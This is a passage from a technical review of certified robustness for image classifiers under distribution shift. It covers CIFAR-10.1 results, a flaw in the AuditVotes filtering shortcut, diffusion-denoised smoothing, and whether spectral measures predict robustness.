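The loss grows with the radius, so the classifier loses a larger share of its certificates than of its correct answers on the new photographs. The area under the curve up to radius 0.7, a rough stand-in for the ACR, is about 29% smaller on CIFAR-10.1. The Gaussian-trained network of Jiachen Sun and colleagues lost 21% of its ACR on average over the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and 35% on the low-frequency group. Ordinary new photographs can thus reduce certified robustness as much as a typical corruption does, though not as much as fog.

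A second new collection, CIFAR-10.2, gave similar results. With ten times as many noisy copies, the same network had an accuracy of 63.0% and a certified accuracy of 26.5% at radius 0.5.

### Four valid rows and one invalid one

The CIFAR-10.1 experiment was mainly meant to test a shortcut in AuditVotes, a published method that keeps a noisy copy only if the network gives its top class a probability above 0.9. AuditVotes then uses the winning class's share of the kept copies as p_A.

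That substitution breaks the proof. The standard theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event, such as "the copy is kept and classified as A", can change as the image moves. The share of kept copies classified as A is a ratio, and its denominator, the chance of keeping a copy, also changes as the image moves. If the filter discards nine copies out of ten and 90% of the rest are classified as A, the substitution puts 0.9 into the formula instead of 0.09.

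Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample with a single number as input and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and copies above 1, which vote for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the kept votes, which gives a supposed radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The joint probabilities of being kept and classified as 0 or 1 are Φ(−0.9) and Φ(−1.1). Putting these into the two-class formula gives

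½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is exactly right.

Their table for CIFAR-10.1 has five rows, and four of them are valid certificates. One is ordinary smoothing, and the other three use joint probabilities for the filtered classifier, with different bounds on the runner-up. At radius 0.5 the rows compare as follows:

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% | Yes |
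| Filter, bound from counts of each rival class | 31.4% | 17.1% | Yes |
| Filter, bound from winning and discarded copies | 32.2% | 17.6% | Yes |
| Filter, the smaller of both bounds | 32.0% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Filter, share of kept copies | 60.1% | 44.1% | No |

The invalid row looks by far the best. It also makes the shift look milder, with a relative loss of 27%, compared with 45% for the same filtered classifier under valid bounds. On CIFAR-10.1, the network's predictions were uncertain more often, and the share of copies kept fell from 49% to 35%. The invalid formula leaves out the discarded copies, so it misses that part of the loss.

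The error has practical consequences. Khilji and colleagues picked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 without looking at the model's outputs and searched for label changes inside the supposed radius. They confirmed twelve, using 250,000 fresh noisy copies at each end. Their tests also suggest leaving the filter out, because the best of the nine thresholds they compared on separate CIFAR-10 images was zero, which discards nothing.

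### Is the CIFAR-10.1 shift a low-frequency one?

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, compared the spectra of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and found the difference concentrated at low frequencies, as it is for brightness and contrast corruptions. At first sight, the frequency explanation therefore seems to apply to the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 after all.

Every corrupted image in CIFAR-10-C has a clean original, so one can subtract the two and take the spectrum of the difference. The images in CIFAR-10.1 have no originals, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues averaged the power spectra of each class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and subtracted the averages. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so two sets that differed by the same percentage at every frequency would still show their largest absolute difference there. One would therefore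 expect a low-frequency difference between almost any two collections of photographs, and finding one does little to explain why a classifier fails.

Accuracy on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 can be predicted very well from accuracy on CIFAR-10, without any spectral measurement. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the two accuracies against each other for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10. On a suitably stretched scale, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.995). Across the paper's experiments, older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same kind of line as neural networks. If the shift reduced each model's accuracy according to the frequencies it uses, one would expect more scatter among such different models.

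This evidence is inconclusive, because accuracy under CIFAR-10-C's fog corruption also follows a line (R² = 0.990), even though fog has a clear frequency signature. The trend does not hold under Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues also found no regular trend on tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

Certificates that cover a corruption also do not apply to new photographs, which have no clean image to measure the change from. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adapts the smoothing noise to the variation between real samples near the input. This could give more useful guarantees about natural changes to an image, but it does not by itself guarantee accuracy on a new collection of photographs.

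### A shift made by the denoiser

In denoised smoothing, certification itself creates a distribution shift, because a classifier trained on clean photographs has to label the denoiser's imperfect output. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* traces the shift to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̂, the classifier receives

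x + σ(ε − ε̂)

instead of the original image x. The noise level multiplies the error, so the shift tends to grow with σ. Measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images confirmed this, both in Euclidean distance and by a measure of perceived similarity. The certificate remains valid, because the denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, but p_A falls.

The paper does not analyse the shift by frequency. A denoiser of this kind returns roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and averaging blurs fine detail. The shift therefore probably has a frequency signature, caused by the defence rather than the weather.

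Carlini and colleagues, who introduced diffusion denoised smoothing in 2022, had already fine-tuned the classifier on randomly noised and denoised images. The 2025 remedy trains the classifier on harder examples. For each training image, it draws random noise and then adjusts that noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results needed only one adjustment per image, and the denoiser stays unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

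| Test set and radius | Classifier not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 62.0% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 39.8% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |

Fine-tuning on random noise brings most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and the adjusted noise adds two to seven points. On ImageNet, the two steps contribute about equally, but these gains are uncertain because there were only 100 test images.

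The paper's ACRs are not comparable with those of other studies. The paper gives the usual formula, but its published values match an average over correctly classified images only. The record ACR of 2.886 on handwritten digits cannot be an average over all test images, because the certified accuracies in the same row imply an ACR of at most 2.81. When the ACR on CIFAR-10 is calculated in the usual way from the published curves, the gain over random noise is roughly 2% at σ = 0.25 and 9% at σ = 0.5. The paper reports 6% at both. The larger gain at higher σ fits the explanation that the denoiser's errors matter more there.

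### Do spectral measures predict robustness?

Frequency could still be useful in practice if a spectral measurement could predict which models will cope with a new shift. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues designed such measurements. They keep the phases of one image and move its amplitudes towards those of another in a hundred steps. They record how erratically the model's class probabilities change and the step at which its predicted class first changes. People can still recognise the object in the first image at the end, so a robust model's predictions should hardly change.

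For 33 models based on CLIP, these measurements predicted accuracy on shifted data much better than accuracy on clean images did, often with an R² of 0.9 or more. But each model was a blend of two versions of one of just three networks, one version fine-tuned on ImageNet and one not. Any property that changes steadily from one version to the other would correlate with robustness in such a sample. For CIFAR-10 networks with some connections removed, the measurements did not explain most of the differences under high-frequency corruptions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known measure is consistently the best explanation of robustness to shift, "or even a strong explanation".

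Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, ran a larger test with fewer confounding factors. They compared 48 ImageNet models with the same 50-layer architecture that differed only in training. For each model, they measured accuracy on images containing only low or only high frequencies, relative to its accuracy on intact images. They also measured the frequency band where noise reduces its accuracy most, and its preference for shape over texture. They checked how these measures correlated with performance on four kinds of test: standard images, corrupted or unusually hard photographs, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial attacks.

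No measure predicted performance on all four. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was held fixed, and some trends differed between adversarially trained models and the rest. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a bias towards high frequencies correlated with better generalization, although many researchers had hoped for the opposite and tried to make networks rely more on low frequencies, as people do.

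That finding is unfavorable to noise-trained classifiers, which learn to ignore fine detail, but it is a correlation among unsmoothed networks and doesn't address certified radii. The study also averages over all corruptions, which would hide the success of a spectral measure that predicted accuracy in fog but failed under noise. The result therefore counts against a universal spectral predictor, but not against the narrower claim that smoothed classifiers are weak at low frequencies.

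*Suppress and Diversify* cites this evaluation and looks for the cause inside the network. It measures how much each internal feature changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the image. In an 18-layer network, the share of stable features fell from layer to layer under both Gaussian noise and fog. To test whether feature stability affects robustness, the paper switches off half of the first-layer filters, retrains only a final linear classifier on clean images, and measures the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. The gap was consistently smaller when the more stable half remained.

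A training method based on this idea lowered the mean corruption error of a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. Stability is harder to use for prediction because measuring it requires examples of the corruption. It also doesn't necessarily replace the frequency explanation, since the paper does not report which spatial frequencies the stable filters respond to, and they may be mostly low ones.
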